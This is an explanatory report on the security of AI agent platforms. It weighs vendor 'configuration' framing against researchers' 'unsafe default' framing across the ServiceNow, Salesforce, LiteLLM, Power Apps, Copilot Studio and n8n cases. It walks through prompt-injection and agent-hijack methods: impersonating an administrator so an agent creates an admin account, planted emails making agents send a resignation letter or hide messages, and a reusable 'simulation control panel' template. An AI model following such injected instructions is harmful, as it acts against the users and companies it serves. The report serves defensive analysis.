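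An attacker could get in through Virtual Agent, ServiceNow's older chatbot, which can receive messages from outside services such as Slack. ServiceNow had added new connections to it for AI agents. They used the same secret credential for every customer, so anyone who learned it could contact the chatbot of any company where the connections were active. The connections also matched a sender to an employee's account by email address alone, without MFA, so an attacker who knew an administrator's address could send messages as that administrator.

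AppOmni considered the risk from these two weaknesses "relatively minimal" on their own. At most, an attacker could send a deceptive message to a human support worker under an employee's name, and the replies went to an address the attacker didn't control. Agents made the risk much greater. Costello found an internal route that could start any active agent, even one the customer had never deployed to a channel. ServiceNow had also given every customer the Record Management agent with the same identifier. Posing as an administrator, Costello used it to create an account with full administrator rights.

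The agent asked for confirmation before creating the account. Costello sent a second message telling it to go ahead, and the platform accepted this as the administrator's approval without verifying who sent it.

ServiceNow fixed the flaw on 30 October, a week after the report, by changing the credential and removing the powerful agent. It emailed customers the same day. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) followed on 12 January. ServiceNow wrote this CVE Record itself, as the CNA for its own products. The record gives the flaw a CVSS 4.0 score of 9.3. CyberScoop reported that ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix.

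### Why one flaw got a CVE ID and the other did not

BodySnatcher let a stranger bypass authentication and act as any employee, through a fault in components that ServiceNow had shipped to its customers. The Now Assist attack needed an account inside the company and a privileged colleague who would run an agent on the planted ticket, and the platform identified every user correctly at each step. No customer could want a secret that it shares with every other customer, while many may want agents that can call on one another. These are good reasons to rate BodySnatcher as far more severe, and decent reasons to treat the two cases differently.

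But the customer's ability to change a setting is a poor way to separate them. AppOmni notes that ServiceNow customers can require MFA on such connections, though they must also adapt a script for it to take effect. It describes the causes of BodySnatcher, too, as "configuration choices". ServiceNow made those choices and accepted responsibility for them, and it also chose the three discovery defaults.

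The Now Assist attack also got around a permission, at least from the low-privileged user's side. The access rules barred this user from reading the confidential ticket, but the user read it anyway. ServiceNow would presumably answer that the agent read the ticket with an administrator's valid rights and that the user then read only their own ticket. Both descriptions are accurate. In the BodySnatcher record, ServiceNow classified the weakness as CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges, which would also fairly describe an agent that summarises a ticket with all of an administrator's powers.

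The disruption each remedy would cause customers may have influenced ServiceNow's response. ServiceNow could repair BodySnatcher by replacing a credential and withdrawing an example agent, which customers would hardly notice, but turning discovery off would take away a feature that some of them use. This is an inference from the two remedies, but it fits what ServiceNow did.

In its fix for BodySnatcher, ServiceNow withdrew the Record Management agent, the more powerful agent that a weaker one had used in Costello's earlier Now Assist attack. The default settings that had let the weaker agent discover it were a separate issue. AppOmni warns that customers can build agents that are just as powerful.

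### Five CVE IDs for Salesforce Industry Clouds

Costello had tested a similar boundary at Salesforce a few months earlier, without a language model. Salesforce's industry clouds are versions of its software for sectors such as healthcare and finance. Customers adapt them with OmniStudio, a set of low-code tools. The tools include FlexCards, which display data, and Data Mappers, which fetch and transform it.

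On 10 June 2025 AppOmni reported that Salesforce had issued CVE IDs for five of Costello's findings and that the other 16 were the customers' responsibility. The total of 21 fits AppOmni's phrase "over 20". Infosecurity Magazine's *Researcher Finds Five Zero-Days and 20+ Misconfigurations in Salesforce Cloud* could be read as giving a total of 25 or more, while Doyle (2025), in *AppOmni Uncovers Five Zero-Days and 15 Critical Misconfigurations in Salesforce Industry Cloud*, has 15 instead of 16. Doyle's number may come from AppOmni's list by feature, which has 18 entries, or 15 without the three that appear to describe flaws that received IDs. All three sources agree on the five IDs.

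| CVE ID | What went wrong | Remedy, according to AppOmni and Infosecurity Magazine |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-43697 | Data Mappers skipped field-level permissions by default and returned encrypted values as readable text | A setting the customer must turn on |
| CVE-2025-43698 | FlexCards ignored field-level permissions when querying data | A setting the customer must turn on |
| CVE-2025-43699 | FlexCards checked a required permission only on the user's side, where an attacker could bypass it | Fixed by Salesforce |
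| CVE-2025-43700 | FlexCards showed encrypted data to users without permission to view it | Fixed by Salesforce |
| CVE-2025-43701 | FlexCards let guests who had not logged in read stored settings | Fixed by Salesforce |

In each of the five, Salesforce offered a permission or protection that one of its own tools failed to enforce. That seems to be how Salesforce decided which issues were its responsibility. Some of the issues it left to customers are clearly different, such as passwords that a developer has written directly into a component. Others are harder to classify. AppOmni's list includes nested actions that skip permission checks, and custom code that unauthorised users can run by default.

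CVE-2025-43697 matters most for the argument about defaults. Salesforce acknowledged in *Introduction*, a post about the findings, that the exposure "occurred by default unless a specific configuration setting was enabled", but still assigned a CVE ID. Less than a year before PipeLeak, Salesforce had accepted that a product can be vulnerable because a protective setting is off. The Data Mapper ignored an existing permission, whereas PipeLeak's agent had permission to send email, but the existence of a setting evidently didn't rule out a CVE ID in the earlier case.

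Salesforce and AppOmni also meant different things by a fix. A Salesforce spokesperson told Infosecurity Magazine that the company had resolved every issue in the research. SC Media quoted Costello saying that two of the five still required customers "to take measures to keep themselves secure". Documentation from Gearset, which makes tools for Salesforce developers, supports Costello, because it still describes the Data Mapper check as something an organisation may or may not have enforced. For those two flaws, "resolved" seems to have meant that Salesforce had given customers a way to protect themselves.

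### Whether shared responsibility fits a setting nobody chose

A default has features of both of Salesforce's first two layers. It takes effect without the customer doing anything, as in the Foundational layer, but the customer can change it, as in the Configurable layer. Vendors tend to assign responsibility for the setting to whoever can change it, usually the customer.

Holding the customer responsible makes sense when the customer has actively created the exposure. If an administrator makes a private folder public, the provider can fairly say that the administrator exposed it. OpenAI likewise makes the customer responsible for constraining and checking "the access it grants". But in the Now Assist case, the ticket-reading agent could access the Record Management agent because both were published to the same place, even though nobody at the customer had deliberately granted that access.

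A vendor could reply that publishing an agent is itself a choice, and that a large company's administrators ought to read the manual first. That argument is stronger for ServiceNow now that it has revised its documentation, since a customer who reads a clear warning and leaves discovery on has arguably accepted the risk. Customers who published agents before the revision had less information about that risk. In TechTarget, the Forrester analyst Will McKeon-White wondered how well organisations would work out the right thresholds for ServiceNow's newer agents "on their own". The argument is weaker still for someone like the furniture company's salesperson, who has no security training.

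A vendor can follow the shared responsibility model and still ship restrictive defaults. Cloudera, which sells the agent-building platform Agent Studio, begins its page on shared responsibility with the protections it turns on for everyone. Users must log in, the platform denies access unless someone has explicitly granted it, and it isolates the code that users write for their tools.

Shared responsibility is more convincing as a guide to what a customer should do now than as an explanation of who caused the exposure. A company that learns about agent discovery today should put its weak and powerful agents in separate teams, as AppOmni advises, regardless of who was at fault for grouping them, but that duty doesn't show that the company chose to group them.

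### What vendors gain from open defaults

Vendors publish their defaults more readily than their reasons for them, so some of what follows is documented and some is inference.

Platforms compete for people who can't program, and those people need to succeed quickly. Vendors advertise to them and promote convenience. Microsoft's Connected Agents, for example, lets one Copilot Studio agent call on another, and Zenity Labs' *Connected Agents* compares its appeal to a programmer's wish to reuse code instead of copying it. The feature is on by default and gives companies little visibility into which agents have connected, according to eSecurity Planet's *Copilot Studio Feature Enables Silent AI Backdoors*. Microsoft introduced the feature at its Build 2025 conference, where the company also named "Secure by Default" as one of three priorities for Copilot Studio's security (Microsoft, 2025).

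Vendors seem to leave settings open so that a beginner's first agent will work, but this is an inference. Costello also thought it "reasonable to assume" that ServiceNow had built BodySnatcher's connections that way to give users a smoother experience. AppOmni wrote that the Salesforce flaws "weren't bugs" but "design decisions made for usability". Neither Costello nor AppOmni based these remarks on a vendor's own explanation.

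The appeal of autonomy is much better documented. ServiceNow tells customers of its Otto assistant that "You get the result without managing the work." John Aisien, a ServiceNow senior vice president, told reporters in early 2026 that the company had to move to "autonomous, end-to-end work", TechTarget reported. ServiceNow said at the same briefing that its agents already handled more than 90% of its own employees' IT requests. Frequent approval steps would weaken that pitch. Yet ServiceNow starts multi-agent workflows in supervised mode, so the sales message doesn't determine every default.

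Compatibility is a documented problem, as Microsoft's warning about background agents shows. It may also explain why Salesforce made the Data Mapper check optional, though this is an inference. Enforcing the check for everyone could have emptied fields on screens that customers' staff used every day.

Vendors can also make money by keeping security optional. Salesforce sells add-on protection, and a vendor can't charge extra for protection it includes as standard. That isn't enough to conclude that Salesforce shipped Agentforce without requiring approval for emails for this reason, especially since the approval step was available to customers anyway.

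Admitting a defect creates work for a vendor that a documentation update avoids. After accepting BodySnatcher as a defect, ServiceNow notified its customers, supplied patches to those who run the software themselves and published a vulnerability record with a near-maximum severity score. Salesforce also emailed its customers about the five OmniStudio flaws. Vendors may prefer the word "configuration" partly for this reason, but the evidence is circumstantial. ServiceNow did admit the BodySnatcher defect and repaired it within a week, so a general reluctance to admit mistakes can't by itself explain how it answered the Now Assist report.

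Vendors sometimes choose the safer default despite these incentives. Microsoft, for example, turns on authentication by default in Copilot Studio and shows makers security warnings when they publish an agent, even though both slow beginners down.

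## Why researchers call an unsafe default a product defect

Vendors treat a default setting as the customer's responsibility because the customer can change it. Researchers who disagree start from what customers actually do, and their argument has four steps:

1. Most customers leave settings as they found them.
2. The vendor understands what a setting exposes better than the customer does.
3. The vendor can protect every customer with one change. Without it, each customer has to discover the setting and change it alone.
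4. The vendor should therefore ship the safe setting and let customers who need a looser one choose it.

At the fictional furniture company, a default that limited replies to the address in the customer's record would have stopped the theft by email. A company that needed to write to other people could have loosened the setting on purpose.

These steps support a claim about what a vendor ought to do, but they don't quite show that the product is defective. That conclusion also depends on the view that a product is faulty if it leaves people exposed when they use it in the ordinary way, even if the code does what its designers intended. Some researchers argue that vendors ought to act without making this further claim about defects.

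### CISA's Secure by Design principles

CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* is the main official statement of the argument. The US cybersecurity agency published this guide in April 2023 and expanded it that October, together with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from a dozen other countries. It says a product is "secure by default" if it resists the most common attacks as delivered, at no extra charge and without further work by the customer. It also says that secure settings should be the baseline and that the complexity of configuring them "should not be a customer problem", because IT staff rarely have time to study every option. The guide compares secure defaults to seatbelts, which carmakers include in every new car.

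Customers may still loosen the settings, but the product should make them aware of the added risk. The guide distinguishes a "hardening" guide, which lists what customers should tighten after they install a product, from a "loosening" guide, which starts from a safe product and explains the risk of relaxing it. By these definitions, Microsoft's February list of ten Copilot Studio "misconfigurations" is mostly a hardening guide.

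CISA and its partners also apply the principles to makers of AI systems, although they say some practices may need adapting. They wrote in 2023, before agent platforms were in wide use, so applying their text to an agent's email settings takes some interpretation. They also say that the burden of security should not fall "solely" on the customer, which allows for shared responsibility. Researchers and vendors disagree about which settings the customer should have to think about.

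The guide's recommendations to manufacturers aren't binding. CISA, the agency behind the guide, has lost roughly a third of its staff, and in August lawmakers asked Congress's watchdog to assess the damage, as DiMolfetta reported in *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts* (2026). A strategy from October gives the agency a year to review its services and puts more weight on threats to critical infrastructure, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (2026).

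The programme's former leaders, Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, have since started their own organisation to take the work further. At CISA they had helped persuade hundreds of companies to pledge to build safer products, as DiMolfetta noted in *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* (2026). The principles remain available, and CISA asks manufacturers on its website to sell products whose default settings make them safe "out of the box". But the agency probably has less capacity to press vendors than it did in 2023.

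### How many operators kept LiteLLM's example key

Most customers seem likely to keep the defaults, but good measurements are rare. The cloud security company Wiz published one in September, in a report on LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that companies run between their applications and the AI models they pay for. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reported that 9.6% of 3,074 gateways on the public internet accepted the example administrator key from the setup instructions or required no key.

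Wiz found the gateways in February through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected systems. According to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026), 191 of the 294 gateways that accepted the example key had no key set and would have accepted anything, while the other 103 still had the value from the setup guide. With that key, an outsider can read the company's credentials for every AI provider it uses and run up charges on its accounts. If the gateway connects to internal tools, the outsider may be able to use those too.

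In the scan, nine in ten operators had set their own key, which on its face contradicts the claim that most customers keep defaults. But this default is one of the hardest to overlook, because a comment in the setup guide tells operators to replace the key before any real use, and people who install their own gateway usually have some technical skill. If one in ten such operators ignored a plain warning about an administrator key, the share who leave an obscure setting unchanged is probably higher, though the scan doesn't show by how much.

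The count has other limits too. Wiz could count only gateways that Shodan had found on the public internet, so it missed companies that kept theirs on a private network and may have been more careful in general. Some of the servers it did count may have been test systems with nothing to steal. When Wiz repeated the scan in August, it found more than 85,000 instances, but most appeared to be tests or honeypots (decoys researchers set up to attract attackers). The Hacker News concluded that the two counts can't be compared and that there is no current figure.

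LiteLLM's security policy lists attacks that depend on a setup mistake, such as not setting a key, as "explicitly not in scope". Yet in version 1.82.0, released in February, the project removed the worst of these defaults, which treated every visitor to a gateway without a key as an administrator. It did not assign a CVE ID, and it left the example key in place. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) reports that two common ways of installing the software still include that key. Secure by Design advice tells manufacturers to eliminate default passwords, according to a summary by the law firm ZwillGen.

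Attackers evidently expect to find unchanged defaults. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* reports that most of the hostile requests researchers recorded against LiteLLM carried either no key or a well-known default one. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* also describes attackers probing decoy systems. Neither work counts how many operators are exposed. For n8n, Langflow and Flowise, three popular self-hosted tools for building AI workflows, nobody appears to have published a 2026 count of unchanged defaults comparable to Wiz's.

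### The Power Apps dispute of 2021

Microsoft had a very similar argument with researchers five years ago, over a product in the same family as Copilot Studio. Power Apps portals let people with little programming experience build public websites that draw on a company's data. Governments used them during the pandemic for vaccination appointments and contact tracing.

A portal kept its data in tables and showed it to visitors through lists. Tables had permissions that blocked anonymous visitors, but those permissions did not apply to lists unless the developer switched on a separate setting, which was off by default. A developer could also turn on a data feed so that other software could read a list. If the feed was on and the list's setting was off, anyone with the web address could download the whole list.

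The security company UpGuard pieced together how widespread this was. UpGuard's *By Design* (2021) gives the sequence:

- On 24 May 2021 an analyst found personal data in one portal's public list, and the owner secured it.
- On 24 June UpGuard reported the wider pattern to Microsoft, with examples.
- On 29 June Microsoft closed the case, having "determined that this behavior is considered to be by design".
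- From 2 July UpGuard contacted the affected organisations itself, 47 in all. They included American Airlines, Ford, Indiana and Maryland.
- By the end of July several government lists were no longer public. UpGuard learned that Microsoft had by then warned its government cloud customers.
- On 23 August UpGuard published its findings. Microsoft had released a tool for checking portals and was making the list permissions active by default on new ones.

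Redmond Magazine's *Power Apps Exposed 38M Records* (2021) and SecurityWeek give the same order of events. The 38 million in the headlines is UpGuard's count of exposed records, and one person could appear in several. Exposure doesn't mean that criminals took the records. Indiana later used Microsoft's logs to confirm that nobody except UpGuard had accessed the state's data.

Microsoft's documentation had described the behaviour accurately and warned developers about it, but UpGuard argued that the warning had not worked. Several government bodies told UpGuard that they had reviewed the security of their portals without noticing the problem. Microsoft's own teams had made the same mistake, and one of their portals exposed 332,000 contacts from a payroll support service, with email addresses and employee IDs. This is the strongest evidence against the view that customers were careless, because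 a county health department could hardly be expected to follow a warning that Microsoft employees had not acted on.

A Microsoft representative responded that only a small subset of customers had configured portals this way, as Jercich reported in *Cybersecurity company flags Microsoft Power Apps data leak of 38M records*. UpGuard had found more than a thousand open lists on a few hundred portals, but neither side gave the total number of portals, so Microsoft may have been right about the proportion. The representative added that Microsoft's main design tool already used strong privacy settings by default and that the company was changing its other tools to match. A safe default was therefore practical.

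UpGuard agreed with Microsoft that the default was not, strictly speaking, a software vulnerability. But it called the problem "a platform issue that requires code changes" and wanted Microsoft to handle it through the same process as vulnerabilities. This position is weaker than calling the product defective, but harder for a vendor to reject, because UpGuard accepted Microsoft's definition and asked only for a fix.

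### Connected Agents and what customers can't see

The Power Apps case also supports the claim that vendors understand the risk better than customers do. Microsoft ran the service, so it held the access logs. Customers had to ask Microsoft for those logs to find out whether anyone had downloaded their data.

Copilot Studio customers have also had trouble monitoring their agents. In December 2025, Zenity Labs tested what an owner can see when other agents use their agent through Connected Agents, a feature that is on by default. Copilot Studio did not give the owner a list of connected agents. When a connected agent used the owner's agent, nothing appeared on the activity page for the owner's agent, which is meant to record what that agent has done.

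In Zenity's demonstration, a company has built a support agent that sends email from its official address. A departing employee with access to the same Copilot Studio environment builds a second agent and connects it to the first, which lets the second agent send email as the company. eSecurity Planet attributed this to an assumption that all agents in an environment deserve equal trust.

The attacker needs access inside the company, so the danger is narrower than in ShareLeak, where a stranger only had to fill in a form. The danger becomes comparable if someone connects the email agent to another agent that the public can chat with. Zenity advised customers to assume that any agent with the feature enabled is open to "the entire internet anonymously". That advice is prudent but describes the worst case. Zenity also wrote that a colleague needs editing rights to an agent before connecting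 to it.

Microsoft does not seem to have responded publicly to Zenity's findings. There is also no public sign that it has reversed the default, as it did for Power Apps portals.

Other researchers have found similar gaps in what customers can see. Datadog Security Labs found that changes to certain Copilot Studio settings did not produce the log entries described in Microsoft's documentation. Simon Maxwell-Stewart of BeyondTrust said that most organisations give agents broader permissions than they realise. The access builds up "quietly through the agent's tools, knowledge, and identity", he said in TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*. The vendor designed how the tools combine, but a maker sees only one tool at a time.

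Vendors are right that customers know their own data and business better. A strict default suits this, because customers can use that knowledge to decide whether to loosen the setting.

### What broke when n8n tightened its defaults

n8n is an automation tool in which users build workflows, including AI agents, from steps called nodes. Companies can run it on their own servers or use n8n's cloud. In December 2025 the company released version 2.0 and, with it, a long list of stricter defaults, under the theme "secure by default". According to n8n's *v2.0 Breaking changes*, the new version

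- disables the Execute Command node, which runs any command on the server, and a second node that watches local files
- runs users' code in an isolated process and blocks it from reading the server's environment variables, where operators often keep passwords
- limits nodes that handle files to a single folder
- requires authentication at the addresses that outside services use to complete a login.

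n8n had wanted to make some of these changes for a long time. It explained that each one could break customers' workflows, and that it allows such changes only in a major version. The previous major version came out in July 2023, so customers ran with the looser settings for almost two and a half years. n8n now plans to release one or two major versions a year.

It also tried to soften the change. A migration report lists every workflow that will break and ranks the problems by severity. The older version received security fixes for another three months. For most of the new defaults, the documentation names the setting that restores the old behaviour.

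Some workflows broke anyway. In the forum thread *Execute Command Node has removed*, a user who relied on the node to process video and run custom scripts wrote that its absence was "blocking several of my automations". In *[v2.2.3] Cannot publish/activate workflow*, another user reported that workflows that ran on version 1 could no longer go live after the upgrade. In *Unable to re-enable Execute Command node in n8n 2.0*, a third user knew the node was off by default and tried to turn it back on, but used a different setting from the one in the migration notes, and it didn't work.

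Three threads are too few to show how common the trouble was, but they do show that the disruption vendors warn about is real and affects customers who hadn't changed how they used the product. They also suggest that the disruption is fairly minor when the vendor documents how to restore the old behavior. Another user replied to the first complaint by quoting n8n's migration notes, and said the fix had worked.

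### Do customers simply switch strict defaults off?

Critics of strict defaults expect frustrated customers to turn the protection off altogether, and n8n's documentation partly supports this view. A user can restore the Execute Command node by removing it from the list of disabled nodes or by emptying the list, which enables everything on it. Emptying the list is quicker, and it is the example in the documentation. Similarly, a user can switch off the isolated process's security measures to restore one JavaScript function, though n8n discourages this and suggests two better solutions first.

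Copilot Studio has had a similar problem. Embrace The Red's *Protect Your Copilots* describes a builder who chose Microsoft's sign-in option for a chatbot and got an error message. The builder then picked "No Authentication" because that made the chatbot work, which let anyone talk to it.

This objection is weaker than it first appears. A customer who empties n8n's list ends up about where version 1 left everyone, and customers who never touch the list are better off than before. The strict default would do harm only if it drove customers to settings more dangerous than the old default. The Copilot Studio builder may be such a case, since a less demanding sign-in option might have been enough. Nobody seems to have measured how many n8n users restored the old settings, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

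Vendors can also allow narrow exceptions. A customer who can lift one restriction for one workflow has less reason to lift them all. Salesforce's new approval default, for example, applied to email actions but not to an agent's searches.

### Who decides what counts as insecure?

One objection to calling an unsafe default a defect is that "insecure" is an opinion about how other people should use a product, since a setting that endangers one customer may be the reason another bought it. Microsoft advertised anonymous access as a leading feature of Power Apps, and a vaccination website has to show its locations and available appointments to everyone. Only the patients' details should have been private.

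Wiz and LiteLLM presented the severity of one flaw in the LiteLLM gateway very differently. The flaw let an administrator run any code on the server, and Wiz stressed that the code ran with full control of the gateway's container. LiteLLM's advisory, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3478* (2026) reproduces, scores it 2.1 out of 10, or "low", partly because an attacker would need high privileges. But the advisory also says that on gateways without a key, callers could count as administrators. Wiz's scan found 191 gateways without a key, where anyone on the internet potentially had those privileges. The disagreement is mainly about whether to score the product as its makers meant it to run or as some operators ran it.

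n8n's Execute Command node has ended up at the other end of the scale. It does exactly what its name promises, yet it has a CVE ID and scores of 8.7 and 8.8 under two versions of CVSS, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-71380* (2026). The maintainers changed nothing in the node's code. They recommended disabling it by default wherever nobody needs it, according to Snyk's *n8n@2.0.0 vulnerabilities*. Here a feature that works as designed counts as a vulnerability, and the remedy is a different default.

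Vendors also differ on which unsafe defaults they treat as defects. Paperclip, an open-source platform for running teams of agents, had a local mode that treated every request from the same computer as coming from an administrator. Researchers at Oasis Security showed that a malicious web page could send such requests through a developer's browser. Paperclip's developers patched this flaw and two others, as Mascellino reported in *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands* (2026), although they could have said that local mode was only for trusted machines.

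Researchers have two ways to make the judgement less subjective. One, from CISA's guide, is to check whether a product withstands "prevalent exploitation techniques" as delivered, which excludes exotic attacks. The other comes from UpGuard, which argued that a vendor should change the product when many customers keep making the same mistake. An administrator key that is missing or printed in a public guide clearly fails both tests, because almost nobody wants strangers to run their gateway. The tests are less decisive about an agent that can email any address, since plenty of companies need one. For settings like that, the case for a strict default depends on how many customers would have to loosen it, a number vendors rarely publish.

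"Secure by default" also means different things to different organizations. When Microsoft used the phrase for Copilot Studio in 2025, it mainly referred to built-in protection that detects and blocks injected instructions while an agent runs. Several access controls, such as requiring everyone who uses an agent to sign in, were options for administrators. CISA uses the phrase to mean that the settings themselves are secure. A filter that is on by default is useful, but it doesn't limit what an agent can reach when the filter misses something, as one of Microsoft's safety mechanisms effectively did with ShareLeak.

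### Researchers who sell the remedy

Most of the companies that publish these findings also sell protection against the flaws they report. In its post on Connected Agents, Zenity recommends its own product where it explains that Copilot Studio shows the owner nothing. Wiz sells cloud security, and UpGuard sells monitoring of supplier risks.

This causes distrust, sometimes among people who accept the findings. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) describes an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports because so many contain "overhyped text", but it calls Zenity's work on a customer-service agent "sobering reading". In 2021, Indiana's chief information officer went further and accused UpGuard of looking for flaws to win business. UpGuard denied this. Its notice to the state had said that it was not a sales pitch, and the company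 said it had never sought business from an organisation after notifying it of a breach.

When a researcher has a commercial interest, it is reasonable to check which cases they pick and how alarming their language is, including Zenity's warning about the entire internet. But that interest doesn't justify dismissing the argument about defaults, because the important facts are easy to check without trusting the seller. Microsoft's own documentation confirmed how Power Apps lists behaved, and LiteLLM's setup guide prints the example key. Arguing for safe defaults can also work against the researcher's commercial interest, because customers would need fewer products to find unsafe settings if vendors shipped safe ones.

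### What self-hosted software can and can't show about hosted services

The best numbers in this debate come from self-hosted software, so they carry over only in part to hosted platforms such as Copilot Studio.

Someone who installs LiteLLM on a server has to read at least some of the instructions, and choosing an administrator key is part of the setup. The furniture company's salesperson builds an agent by describing it in plain language and may never see a settings page. Customers of hosted platforms may therefore keep their defaults more often than LiteLLM's operators do, but Wiz's 9.6% figure can't confirm this. The possible mistakes also differ, because the vendor manages a hosted platform's own administrator key and the customer can't leave it unset.

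People outside Microsoft also cannot scan Copilot Studio to count the agents running with an open recipient field or with Connected Agents left on. Wiz could test thousands of gateways because each one was reachable from the public internet. UpGuard could do something similar with Power Apps, a hosted service, because every portal was a public website.

The claim that one change protects everyone is much stronger for hosted services than for self-hosted projects, where a tighter default reaches only operators who upgrade. In April, LiteLLM fixed a separate flaw that let almost anyone past the login for its connected tools. Attackers were trying it on Wiz's decoys in July, about ten weeks after the patch, according to Expert Insights. LiteLLM now sends its most serious fixes to a private registry first, so that teams can install them before a public patch reveals the weakness. A hosted vendor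 doesn't have to wait for its customers to upgrade. The Execute Command flaw in n8n, for instance, did not affect the company's own cloud, according to the advisory on GitLab.

Even so, a hosted vendor may decide not to use that power on existing customers. Microsoft's new default for Power Apps covered newly created portals, and owners of older ones had to check their own settings. Microsoft went further with Copilot Studio, which once required companies to run a script before it would enforce their data loss prevention policies. In 2025, Microsoft removed that step for existing customers as well as new ones. Mistakes can also do more harm on a hosted service, because a bad change can break every customer's agents on the same day, whereas n8n's users could postpone their upgrade.

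Hosted vendors could settle much of the uncertainty, since they can see which settings their customers use. CISA's guide suggests that manufacturers share what they learn from customers' deployments, such as the uptake of strong authentication. If Microsoft or Salesforce published the share of agents that still run on each default, researchers would no longer have to infer it from a gateway that other people install.

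## The view that prompt injection can only be contained

Some people doubt that anyone can be certain of preventing prompt injection. They disagree both with vendors who call a hijacked agent a configuration problem that the customer could have prevented and with researchers who call it a product defect that the vendor could have prevented. In their view, both labels misidentify the cause, which is the way language models read text. They have less confidence in keeping hostile text out, so they focus on what a hijacked agent could do.

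### Who holds this view

David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), made this argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the agency published in December 2025. He wrote that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data. He advised engineers to stop treating prompt injection as a form of code injection and to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". An ordinary confused deputy is a program that can be tricked into misusing its permissions, and engineers can fix that flaw. He argued that with a language model they can only make such misuse rarer or less harmful. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

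Microsoft, by contrast, classified ShareLeak as command injection, which points to the text in the form's comments field. The CWE catalogue has a separate entry for confused deputies, which would point to the agent's permissions, because the agent could email customer records to anyone while reading a stranger's comment.

Two weeks after the NCSC, OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about the agent in its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to online scams. OpenAI had trained a model to look for attacks on Atlas. In one attack the model found, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent read a planted email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI then trained Atlas to resist the attacks it had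 discovered, but said that firm guarantees were hard to give. The headline of Nolan's *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) quotes experts who call the risks "a feature not a bug".

The Decoder called the comparison with scams misleading. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) gives a more useful version. A support worker who can issue refunds will sometimes believe a dishonest customer, so the employer's software caps the refund. OpenAI wants similar limits on agents, so that the impact of manipulation "is constrained, even if some attacks succeed".

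In May 2026 six security agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK gave stricter advice. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) says organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give them broad access to sensitive data. The invented furniture company's agent, which opens a customer database for anyone who fills in a form, would be hard to justify under that advice, although vendors promote similar customer-service agents.

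None of this proves that prompt injection will always be possible. David C wrote only that it may never be fully mitigated, and OpenAI expects that a "maximally intelligent" model would resist manipulation better than a person does. But people often fall for scams, so a model that does better than a person could still be manipulated.

### How often injections succeed

Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI systems, ran a three-week public competition with several AI companies and the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues published the results in March 2026 in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models.

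The organisers wrote 41 scenarios, each with an agent in the middle of an ordinary task and one piece of outside content that the participant could write. In one, the agent is checking a user's inbox, and the participant writes a marketing email that must make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. In most scenarios, an attempt counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer to the user gave no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the answer.

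Participants hijacked every model at least some of the time, with 8,648 successes in all. These were the rates for five of the models:

| Model | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |

Participants had an easier job than most real attackers because they could read the agent's conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they needed to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as a measure of how secure real products are.

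The rates could also be too low for the furniture company, though, because nobody reads its agent's final answer and an attacker wouldn't need to hide anything. When only harmful actions are counted, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 1% and 3% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Agents that used business tools, as the furniture company's does, were also easier to hijack than coding agents, with 4.8% of attempts succeeding compared with 2.5%.

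Successful attacks were often reusable. One template told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. With small changes, it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. On a hosted platform, thousands of customers may run agents on the same few models, and an attacker can try the same text on all of them.

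All of these models are now old, and newer ones seem harder to hijack. When the organisers replayed 2,679 successful attacks, 16% worked against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 1 September, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on an outside benchmark for indirect prompt injection. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model matched or beat Claude Opus 5 on every injection test in the card.

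OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 were more mixed. The model rarely failed when attacked directly through the chat, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). A public form exposes an agent to the second kind of attack.

### Why a low rate still matters

An attacker who fails can fill in the form again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

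P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

At the lowest attack success rate in the competition, 0.5%, a single form entry will almost certainly fail. After 139 entries, the attacker has an even chance of having succeeded at least once. The table also includes a hypothetical model that is ten times as robust.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
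| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 92% |
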